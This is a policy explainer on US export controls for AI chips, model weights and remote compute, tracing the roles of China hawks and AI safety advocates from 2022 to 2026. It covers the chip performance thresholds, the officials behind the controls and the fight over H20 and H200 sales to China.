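# AI Safety Advocates, China Hawks and US Export Controls

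## What do US export controls on AI restrict, and who are the "China hawks" and "AI safety advocates"?

US export controls on artificial intelligence are federal rules that forbid the transfer of AI technology to foreign countries or persons, or require a license for it. Most of them cover the advanced chips used to train and run AI models and the machines that make those chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. China has been the main target since October 2022, when BIS issued its first broad rule on AI chips.

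Two groups are prominent in the debate over these rules. China hawks want US policy to focus on countering the Chinese government as a strategic rival. AI safety advocates want to reduce the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, whoever builds it. The two groups often support the same rule for different reasons. Critics have accused the safety advocates both of being soft on China and of secretly being behind the controls.

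### What the government can restrict

US export controls on AI target chips first because chips are physical goods that customs can stop, while algorithms and data move over networks. Chips provide compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. BIS gave military and human-rights reasons, writing that China was using such hardware to design weapons, including nuclear weapons, to speed up military planning and to monitor its own citizens. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, but factories in Taiwan make them. BIS controls those chips through "foreign direct product" rules, which apply US law to a foreign-made item when its maker relied on certain US software or technology.

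The same rule covered chipmaking machines, such as tools that lay down metal in openings less than 40 nanometres wide. Without a limit on machines, China could eventually make its own replacements for the chips it could no longer buy. BIS also required "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China, even where the equipment fell outside US export law. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor, to the controls. Welch and Schneider (2024) graded that update no higher than C+ in *Biden's Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*.

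Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing rules for AI chips and controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models. It did not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS repealed it in November 2026. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the weights control among the parts BIS removed.

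A company can also use a chip without owning it, by renting time on one in a data centre abroad. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) treated this remote access as outside its authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the old advice that a provider of computing capacity ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer, so nothing has been exported. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reversed that in practice. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that supplies a large volume of compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing so got 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommender systems for online shops and social media are exempt. WilmerHale points out that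 BIS had earlier lobbied for a bill to give it this authority, apparently thinking it needed one, so the rule's legal basis is less firm than its wording suggests.

The newest control restricts access to AI models. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Mondaq's legal analysis *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the order was new in two ways, because Commerce treated the model itself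 as an item under export law and letting someone use it as an export.

### The legal forms

BIS imposes most controls through general rules that amend the Export Administration Regulations, under powers Congress gave the Commerce Department in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Each item gets a classification number (3A090 for AI chips), and the number determines which destinations need a licence. BIS issued the rules of October 2022, October 2023 and November 2026 as "interim final rules", which take effect without first being published as proposals. When asked why it had not given industry more warning in 2022, BIS said that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. Other departments can also write the rules. According to BIS's announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, and WilmerHale read their authorship as a sign of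 disagreement inside the government.

A seller can export a controlled item with a licence, and the result of the application depends heavily on the review policy BIS has set for the item and destination. Applications normally fail under a "presumption of denial", have a chance under "case-by-case review", and normally succeed under a "presumption of approval". The government can therefore loosen a control considerably without changing the technical definition. It did so in January 2026, when it moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips bound for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists the conditions, including third-party testing of the chips in the United States and a certificate that American buyers have enough supply.

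The Entity List names particular foreign organisations, and sellers need a licence to supply them with items that might not otherwise require one. The 2022 rule widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. BIS had added four of them in 2015 over supercomputers it believed China was using in nuclear weapons work.

Last, BIS can inform a single company by letter that it needs a licence for a specified product or customer. Lawyers call this an "is-informed letter". It is quick, involves no public comment and may come with little explanation. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited legal powers but, The Straits Times reported, gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. He eased them with another letter on 26 June, which exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but did not cover Fable 5.

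### How BIS judges a chip

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it met both of two thresholds. The first was a link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Link speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, and it matters because training a large model means splitting the work among thousands of processors that must keep exchanging results. The second was a score of at least 4,800, which BIS calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers involved. A chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the multiplication compensates for that. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800.

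Nvidia rates its A100, a standard data-centre chip at the time, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The sum is

312 × 16 = 4,992

which is 4% above the line. The A100's links run at 600 gigabytes per second, so it met both tests. Nvidia then made the A800 for China, with the same arithmetic speed and links cut to 400 gigabytes per second. Its score was still 4,992, but it failed the link test and Nvidia could sell it without a licence.

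A year later BIS wrote that certain chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped link speed altogether, the very parameter around which, as CSET (a technology policy centre at Georgetown University) notes, Nvidia had designed its chips for China. The score stayed, with a tidier definition and a name, total processing performance (TPP):

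TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Data sheet figures already include this doubling, so TPP is the listed number of operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The speed must be the one for "dense" calculations, which don't skip zeros. Skipping zeros often doubles the speed advertised on Nvidia's data sheets.

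BIS also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres (leaving out any part that the manufacturer made with older, flat transistors). For data-centre chips the thresholds were:

- a full licence requirement at a TPP of 4,800 or more, or at a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more;
- a lighter regime, in which the seller could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days for an answer, at a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or at a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

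The density rule stops buyers from getting around the controls by buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. If Nvidia split the A100 design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be about 6.0 (4,992 divided by 826 square millimetres), and it would still need a full licence.

The 2023 rule restricted the A800 because its TPP of 4,992 exceeded the 4,800 threshold, and slow links no longer exempted it. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just 32 below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is roughly 2.9, also below the 3.2 that would have brought it into the lighter regime. The H20 therefore fell outside both the stricter and the lighter regimes. The H200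 has a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16), more than three times the 4,800 threshold and nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Covered by the 2022 chip test? | Covered by the 2023 chip test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |
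| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The speeds are Nvidia's specifications, and the other figures are calculated from them. The H200's figure of 15,824 TPP can be roughly checked against outside reporting. The remote-access rule applies above 12 million TPP per data centre or group of linked centres, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That works out to 758 H200 chips, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the news site TechCrunch, puts the number at about 750.

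TPP measures arithmetic only. Running a finished model often depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, which the H20 does faster than the A100. When the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia told investors that the new requirement was based on memory bandwidth and link speed, not TPP.

### Main dates, October 2022 to December 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues its first broad rule on AI chips and chipmaking machines for China.
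- 17 October 2023: BIS replaces the link-speed test with TPP and performance density.
- 2 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and new Entity List entries.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- April 2025: The government requires a licence for H20 sales to China; in July Nvidia says that it has been promised licences.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the AI Diffusion Rule.
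- 15 January 2026: Case-by-case review begins for H200-level chips.
- 12 June 2026: Lutnick orders Anthropic to seek a licence for foreign access to two models.
- 26 June 2026: Lutnick partly exempts one of them, Mythos 5.
- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule; public comment stays open through December, until 19 January 2027.

### China hawks and AI safety advocates

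A "China hawk" is anyone who thinks US policy should be organised around countering the Chinese government as a strategic rival, whether for military, economic or human rights reasons. Some people accept the label and others resent it. Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter ChinaTalk and may not call himself a hawk, summarises the reasoning in a piece written with Welch: the United States is in strategic competition with China; chips and AI will shape the century; hardware is where democracies have the best chance of a lasting advantage; and only aggressive government action can keep it. This reasoning requires AI to be important, but not dangerous in itself.

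An AI safety advocate is a person or organisation whose stated main aim is to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, through accident, misuse or loss of control. A clear example is the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war in a one-sentence public statement in 2023. This concern is not specific to China, since a company in California could also cause such a catastrophe. The term as used here excludes people who work mainly on bias, privacy or copyright in AI.

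China hawks would still want to keep the best chips from the Chinese military even if engineers proved they could control any AI system. Safety advocates also worry about what American companies are building, and would continue to do so if China gave up AI. The two groups' concerns overlap most on misuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the remote-access rule partly by the danger that advanced models could help develop weapons of mass destruction, a concern both groups share.

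Stated aims distinguish the two groups better than funders or employers do. Money and staff move between the same few foundations, companies, think tanks and government offices, and a donor may have different reasons from the person who takes the grant. Part of the dispute is also whether safety advocates secretly steered the chip controls, and defining the groups by funding would partly prejudge that question. Stated aims can be insincere, which is a reason to compare them with what people did.

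Some people belong to both groups. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at the AI company OpenAI, argued in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligent AI could escape human control and that the United States must develop it before the Chinese Communist Party does. Organisations can be harder to classify. Anthropic presents safety as its mission and sells some of the most capable AI models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly for tighter chip controls, which would also hamper his Chinese competitors. The RAND Corporation studies catastrophic risks from AI and has advised the US military for more than seventy years.

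## Who designed the Biden-era chip controls, and how far did AI safety concerns shape them?

The Biden administration issued the first broad rule on AI chips, but US officials had used chips against China before. According to the policy journal American Affairs, China hawks in the first Trump administration came to see American dominance of parts of the chip industry as a "key policy lever", and used it to punish particular Chinese companies and push back against Beijing's chip subsidies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that in 2019 the administration worked with the Dutch government to deny China extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines (CNAS 2025). Only the Dutch company ASML made these machines, which print the finest circuits on chips. The administration also put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on the Entity List that year. When Huawei switched to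 suppliers outside the United States, the Commerce Department stopped foreign factories from making chips for it with American equipment.

Biden's officials went further and limited the AI computing power that anyone in China could buy. Several of the people who reportedly did the key work on these controls had previously worked at CSET, and one of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched threats to human survival at Oxford. Those careers are a large part of the case that AI safety concerns shaped the controls, but the reasons officials gave at the time were mostly military and economic.

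### The plan on paper, 2020 and 2021

Saif Khan, a research fellow at CSET, worked out much of the published case for controls before Biden took office. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) focused on the machines used to make chips, which account for up to 80% of the cost of building a chip factory. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan held more than 90% of the world market for these machines, and China produced about 2%. Khan and Flynn argued that if the three governments blocked sales to China, it could not build advanced factories, and the machines it had already imported would gradually wear out. They estimated that Chinese companies' share of world chipmaking capacity, weighted towards more advanced chips, would fall from 3% to 0.2%. China would have to import its best chips, and the exporting countries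 could decide who got them.

Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to keep selling China those chips for peaceful commercial purposes and to refuse only its military and surveillance apparatus. If commercial sales stopped, they warned, Chinese buyers would turn to Chinese factories, which would then have the customers they needed to catch up.

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, turned this into a decision tree of policy options. The US government should first try to slow China's chip factories. If that failed, it could restrict the software and licensed designs that Chinese engineers use to design chips. Once China depended on imported chips, it could restrict particular uses of them. In 2022, BIS applied one of the later options, a control on chips made abroad with American equipment or software, to AI chips. It left out another of Khan's options, a control on access to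 cloud computing. Khan also suggested that the United States offer to drop the stricter controls if Beijing ended its chip subsidies.

The reasons for controls in these papers are weapons, surveillance and human rights. Khan came closest to the language of AI safety when he wrote that democratic control of chip production would help ensure that new technologies "are developed and deployed safely and ethically". He also listed "advanced AI systems" beside hypersonic and nuclear weapons among the dangers that the best chips make possible. Either a safety advocate or a China hawk could have written that list, and the risk Khan described was that China might use the technology to start arms races or repress people.

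In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), led by former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, gave Congress similar advice. NSCAI's *Chapter 14* called for the United States, the Netherlands and Japan to presumptively deny export licenses for the most advanced chipmaking machines. For AI chips it proposed only controls on particular uses, to keep American companies from contributing to human rights violations. A commission official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Financial Express as *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, that China was aggressively promoting authoritarianism around the world and that the problem came down to semiconductors. According to ETCentric's *National Security Commission on AI Pinpoints Chinese Threat*, the commission wanted the United States to stay two generations ahead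 of China in chipmaking. But it also thought the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or "severing all technology commerce", as Jodi Xu Klein quoted it in the South China Morning Post.

The commission also complained that the Commerce, Treasury and State departments lacked the technical staff to design controls on AI. Congress had told Commerce in 2018 to identify emerging technologies that needed protection, but more than two years later Commerce had not named one. A small group that had already studied the chip supply chain could therefore have a lot of influence if its members joined the government.

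### Sullivan's speech and the October 2022 rule

At the commission's summit in July 2021, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, warned that the country could not take long-term technological leadership for granted and promised to "protect our technological ecosystem", according to a transcript from the White House (2021). On 16 September 2022, he said that the United States had followed a "sliding scale" under which it only needed to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For foundational technologies such as advanced chips, he said, it would now keep "as large of a lead as possible".

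Sullivan based this partly on the war in Ukraine. The United States and its allies had imposed severe technology restrictions on Russia earlier that year, and he said Russia had been forced to use dishwasher chips in military equipment. He concluded that export controls could keep a technology out of an adversary's hands and, if they were broad and lasted long enough, also weaken its forces over time. In the speech, Sullivan grouped AI with other computing technologies, including microelectronics and quantum computing, and valued it for economic growth, scientific discovery and military modernisation. He did not mention AI accidents or loss of control over AI.

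When Sullivan gave the speech that people often treat as the origin of the chip controls, he was explaining a policy that his colleagues had largely settled. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, notes that news of restrictions on Nvidia's and AMD's best AI chips came out on 1 September, two weeks before he spoke. The rule of 7 October then set out the full policy.

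The policy differed from the published advice in important ways:

| | Khan's CSET paper, January 2021 | NSCAI, March 2021 | US policy, autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chipmaking machines | Deny, together with allies | Deny, together with the Netherlands and Japan | Restrict, without waiting for allies |
| Advanced AI chips | Sell for peaceful commercial uses; restrict military and surveillance uses | Restrict uses that violate human rights | Require a licence for any buyer in China |
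| Aim | Keep China dependent on imported chips | Stay two generations ahead in chipmaking | Keep "as large of a lead as possible" |

Security experts noticed both departures. CNAS's *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) called the rule a "risky gamble" because the administration had acted without any other country's support. In another article the same month, CNAS (2023) argued that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American technology while keeping the power to cut it off. This was close to what Khan and Flynn had recommended in 2020. So the officials who imposed the controls had not simply carried out CSET's published plan, even though some of them had worked there.

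### The officials

Ben Buchanan's career is the best documented. He was a professor at Georgetown and a senior fellow at CSET before he joined the government, according to a public interview transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). He then served as director for technology and national security on the National Security Council, and later as White House special adviser on AI. Before Georgetown, he worked on AI policy at Harvard, where he wrote a guide to machine learning for policymakers.

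In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan said that he and others on their way into the Biden administration had "conviction about the importance of computing power", and that "we spent 2021 and 2022 getting the export controls into place". He was proud that they had finished some of the biggest measures "before the whole world woke up". ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a month after the rule, which supports his account of the timing and means the rule cannot have been a reaction to the excitement over chatbots.

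The evidence on the others is less direct. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* says WIRED traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, including Buchanan, Matheny and Tarun Chhabra. Matheny had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had worked at the NSCAI. Chhabra became a technology adviser at the White House and later joined Anthropic. Transformer, an AI policy publication whose main funder has also supported CSET, retells WIRED's account loosely. For example, it says the October 2022 rule restricted model weights, but the government first restricted them in January 2025.

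Careers like these show that an official had heard the arguments about AI catastrophe, but not that he accepted them or that they decided what he did in office. Matheny's years at Oxford are the strongest biographical link to AI safety, but they don't show what he told his colleagues about chips. Chhabra's public case for controls after he joined Anthropic was about competition. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* he said the company emphasised export controls because "hardware is our advantage for the next several years". He was speaking some years after the 2022 controls, for a company that competes with Chinese developers, so the remark is little evidence of his motives at the time either way.

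### Tighter rules and the fight over the Gulf

The later rules followed from Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead for the United States, because any chip that let China catch up was then a reason for a new rule. The first big tightening came in October 2023 and covered both chips and the equipment to make them (Henshall, *What to Know About U.S. Curbs on AI Chip Exports to China*, 2023). CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes 2022 to 2024 as a cycle of action and reaction between the two governments. The December 2024 update fits that description, since China responded within days by banning exports of key minerals to the United States and opening an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024).

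By then the hawks were also disagreeing about exports to countries other than China. Microsoft had agreed a $1.5 billion deal with G42, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and needed export licences to complete it. CNAS's *A Fight Among China Hawks Could Imperil U.S. AI Dominance* (2024) described a split in the Biden administration. A faction under Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo believed that if the United States didn't give foreign partners access to its AI technology, China would supply them instead. Other officials were less willing to give that access, and the administration's national security experts were quietly reviewing the licences. In October 2024, news outlets reported that the Commerce Department might limit exports of AI chips to the UAE and other countries.

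The CNAS article sided with Raimondo's faction and urged the government to take a chance on partnerships like the one with G42. As its title indicates, everyone in the dispute wanted to beat China, but they disagreed about whether selling chips to the Gulf would help. Someone worried about AI itself could have argued for a third position, that data centres for the most capable models should not spread to more countries, regardless of who owned them, but CNAS did not present the dispute in those terms.

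The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to settle such questions worldwide. It limited chip sales to most countries, partly to keep Beijing from buying American chips through third parties, according to The Week's *Will Biden's AI rules keep the genie in the bottle?*. Raimondo, who had led the faction in favour of foreign partnerships, defended the rule, saying that America led the world in AI and chip design and that "it's critical that we keep it that way".

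The rule divided both parties. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) set out the sides:

- John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House select committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Department to encourage it to issue the rule.
- Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned against "draconian restrictions" that would cede ground to China.
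- Nvidia said that the rule would weaken American competitiveness.

Krishnamoorthi's reasons were China's military modernisation, its surveillance state and its persecution of the Uyghurs. Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the conservative Hudson Institute, backed strict controls, arguing that Beijing must not "dominate artificial intelligence". European governments complained that the rule exempted about two dozen close allies but put limits on NATO members such as Poland and Estonia. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS thought a full repeal by the Trump team unlikely, but four months later BIS announced that it would rescind the rule.

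### How powerful officials expected AI to become

By the end of Biden's term, senior officials expected AI to become extremely powerful. In the December 2024 interview at CSIS, Buchanan said the president's national security memorandum on AI had put the technology on a par with nuclear weapons and space flight. He named "making sure the Chinese don't build this technology on their own" as one of the administration's priorities. Three months later, in *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming*, an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, he said the administration had been "building a foundation for something that was coming" after it left office. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Sullivan also spoke about "very powerful artificial intelligence" after leaving office, on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said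 he thought the rivalry with China could withstand the arrival of such AI if both governments managed it carefully.

These statements are the best evidence available because they come from named officials speaking on the record. They are weaker as evidence about 2022, because the officials made them in late 2024 and 2025, when AI had advanced a great deal and they had good reason to present their earlier decisions as far-sighted. Buchanan's phrase about conviction is the main exception, because it refers to what he and others thought before they took office. But he was talking about computing power, and a person can be convinced that computing power decides who leads in AI without expecting AI to endanger humanity.

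Their remarks also treat AI as a source of power, mostly for states. Sullivan said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that frontier AI would bring "strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender. A China hawk would say the same, while the fear particular to safety advocates is losing control of AI. Buchanan cared about safety, but in the CSIS interview he described it as a way to move faster at home. He said that early railways had many accidents, and that when companies and government set safety standards, accidents fell and trains sped up.

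Evidence from anonymous officials supports the same conclusion. Transformer quotes a January 2025 Axios report that every background conversation with "President Biden's high command came back to China". Because the officials are unnamed, readers can't check who spoke or what they wanted the reporters to believe. Even taken at face value, these conversations are evidence of a preoccupation with China.

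The claim that concern about AGI drove the controls from the start is mostly inference. Transformer says that Biden's policy of containing China was "partly driven" by the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance, but it names no official or document from 2022 to support this. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as one half of a strategy to "catapult" the United States towards AGI while holding China back. That may be a fair description of what the policy amounted to, but it is an outside analyst's interpretation, and it again treats AGI as something to win. Someone who mainly feared AGI would have had mixed feelings about the half of the strategy meant to bring it sooner.

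### Would the controls have come without people worried about AI catastrophe?

The US would almost certainly have imposed some controls even without concerns about AI safety. The first Trump administration had already blocked China from getting EUV machines and cut Huawei off from advanced chips, for reasons that did not depend on any theory about AI. The NSCAI recommended tighter limits on chipmaking machines on grounds of military advantage and human rights. Both parties in Congress welcomed the Biden controls, and Republicans "wanted more", The Wire China reported. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Buchanan at CSIS, credited the Biden team with going further than Trump's while using some of the same tools.

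The AI chip rule is harder to explain this way. Trump's officials had mostly targeted particular companies and machines, and both Khan and the NSCAI would have left ordinary chip sales to China open. In October 2022 the government instead restricted sales of the best AI chips to every buyer in China, and it defined those chips partly by the speed of their links to other chips, which matters mainly for training large models. People who had thought hard about how companies train AI probably helped shape the rule. Without them, it might have come after ChatGPT, when many more people in Washington were paying attention to AI, or covered only military buyers.

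Sullivan's account of the Russian sanctions suggests another explanation. If broad restrictions had hurt the Russian military within months, a national security adviser had good reason to try similarly broad ones on China, whatever he thought about AI. Both explanations could be true, and the public record does not show which mattered more to the White House.

Neither explanation requires anyone to have feared an AI catastrophe. Matheny's background makes it plausible that at least one of the people involved did, and officials don't always give their real reasons in public. But BIS cited weapons, military planning and surveillance as its reasons for the rule, Sullivan gave military and economic reasons, and Buchanan cited the importance of computing power. Showing that fear of catastrophe was decisive would require a memo or testimony from 2021 or 2022 in which an official argued for the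 chip limits because AI might escape human control.

The January 2025 control on model weights looks most like the work of a safety advocate, because it restricted AI models themselves. A terrorist with stolen weights could run a dangerous model as easily as a government could. But a China hawk would also want to protect the weights, because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. It is impossible to tell from the control alone which worry led the administration to write it.

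## Who has fought for and against selling AI chips to China since 2025?

President Trump's second administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 AI chip to China in April 2025, promised in July to allow them again, and in December approved the much more powerful H200. Nvidia and its competitor AMD pressed for sales, with support from White House advisers who wanted Chinese companies to keep depending on American technology. China hawks in both parties opposed the sales, along with former security officials and Anthropic. Supporters of sales mostly won in 2025. By early December 2026, opponents had persuaded congressional leaders to put three bills on chips and chipmaking machines into the annual defence bill, but neither chamber had voted on the final version.

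### The H20 and the 15% arrangement

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia and AMD that they needed licences to sell two similar chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in China. Nvidia warned investors that it could lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders it had no other use for. Three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration quietly reversed its policy and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments.

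Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons for the reversal. He said it was part of a trade deal under which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets. He also said that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the United States should sell Chinese developers enough to get them "addicted" to American technology. Hawks disliked the first reason because it made a security rule negotiable. The two sides have argued ever since about whether the second approach would help the United States beat China.

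In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20%. Some lawyers doubted that this was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application. Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, warned that earning money from licences would give the government a reason to approve sales that strengthened Chinese AI.

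It brought in little money. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and summoned Nvidia to ask whether its chips contained a hidden way to track them or switch them off. Nvidia said they did not.

### The case for selling

Supporters of sales usually talked about the "American technology stack". A stack is the set of layers that an AI product depends on: chips, the software for programming them, data centres, models and applications. Their argument depended mostly on the software layer. Many AI developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving that work to another company's chips takes time and money. Supporters argued that Chinese developers have little reason to switch while they can buy Nvidia chips. If they can't buy them, they will learn to use Huawei's chips and fix the faults in its software as they go. Huawei would then have a huge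 home market to itself, and could use the profits to build better chips and sell them abroad.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued against the export controls throughout 2025. In May he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. The same month, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate committee that foreign customers would use other technologies if they could not adopt American ones.

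David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, took up the argument in the White House. He thought that Nvidia could compete for a large part of the Chinese market with an outdated chip, without selling its best ones, and that it would be foolish to hand the whole market to Huawei. Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser on AI, also judged who was winning by market share. In spring 2025 he was still more cautious about China than about other countries, and acknowledged that both Republicans and Democrats worried about what would happen to chips once they were in China.

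This is close to Khan and Flynn's 2020 plan, but theirs depended on denying China the machines to make its own chips. Someone could consistently support both selling chips and tightening controls on the machines, but the politicians who want tighter controls have mostly opposed selling the chips too.

### The case against selling

Opponents thought that China's main weakness in AI was a shortage of computing power and that American companies should not relieve it. Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick in July 2025 that the H20 was well ahead of what Chinese companies could make in large numbers. Later that month, Lutnick received a similar letter from twenty security specialists and former officials, including Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. They argued that the H20 was especially good at running finished models, and that running models had become as important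 to AI progress as training them.

Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, criticised the later H200 decision on the same grounds. He said that China lacked computing power and that Trump was solving the problem for it.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, saw the danger as military. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from his office, quotes him as saying that the winner of the AI race with the Chinese Communist Party "will determine the future of global military superiority". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, worked with Banks on several bills but put more of the blame on Nvidia. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports her warning that the company's pursuit of profit could override national security. In December 2025, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed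 a bill that would have made the Commerce Department refuse, for 30 months, licences for any chips better than those China could already buy. Anthropic also opposed sales, and its chief executive, Amodei, compared them in January 2026 to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Much of the disagreement is about what limits Huawei. American sales in China hurt Huawei if it lacks customers. But if it lacks the machines to make more chips, it will sell everything it produces anyway, and each American chip adds to China's total. The evidence from 2025 favours the second view. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. But his estimate covers only one year, and the sellers argue that in the longer run, profits from a protected market could pay for more factories.

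The Chinese government also influences whether Chinese companies stay dependent on American chips. It had discouraged purchases of the H20, and in December 2025 Sacks himself said that China was rejecting American chips because it wanted to make its own. This weakens the claim that sales would keep Chinese companies tied to Nvidia. But it doesn't prove the hawks right, because the Chinese government is already steering companies towards Huawei and might do so whatever Washington decides.

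### The GAIN AI Act and the H200 decision

In September 2025 Banks and Warren tried to win over people who cared less about China than about the supply of chips at home. Their amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, is known as the GAIN AI Act (Congressional Record, 2025). It would have required chipmakers to fill all outstanding American orders before selling abroad and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Banks called it "simply an American first amendment".

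The Senate passed its defence bill with the amendment in October. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the amendment therefore addressed a problem that did not exist. In early December Huang met Trump and went to Capitol Hill, where he told reporters that the measure would harm the United States.

House and Senate negotiators then left it out of the final bill. Maggie Eastland writes in a report carried by Business Standard that Nvidia led the lobbying to remove it, with White House support. Banks later claimed that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists against him.

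On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. He excluded Nvidia's next two generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. Most Republicans kept quiet about the decision, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, a Business Times opinion article that is otherwise fairly sympathetic to the hawks.

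### Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI

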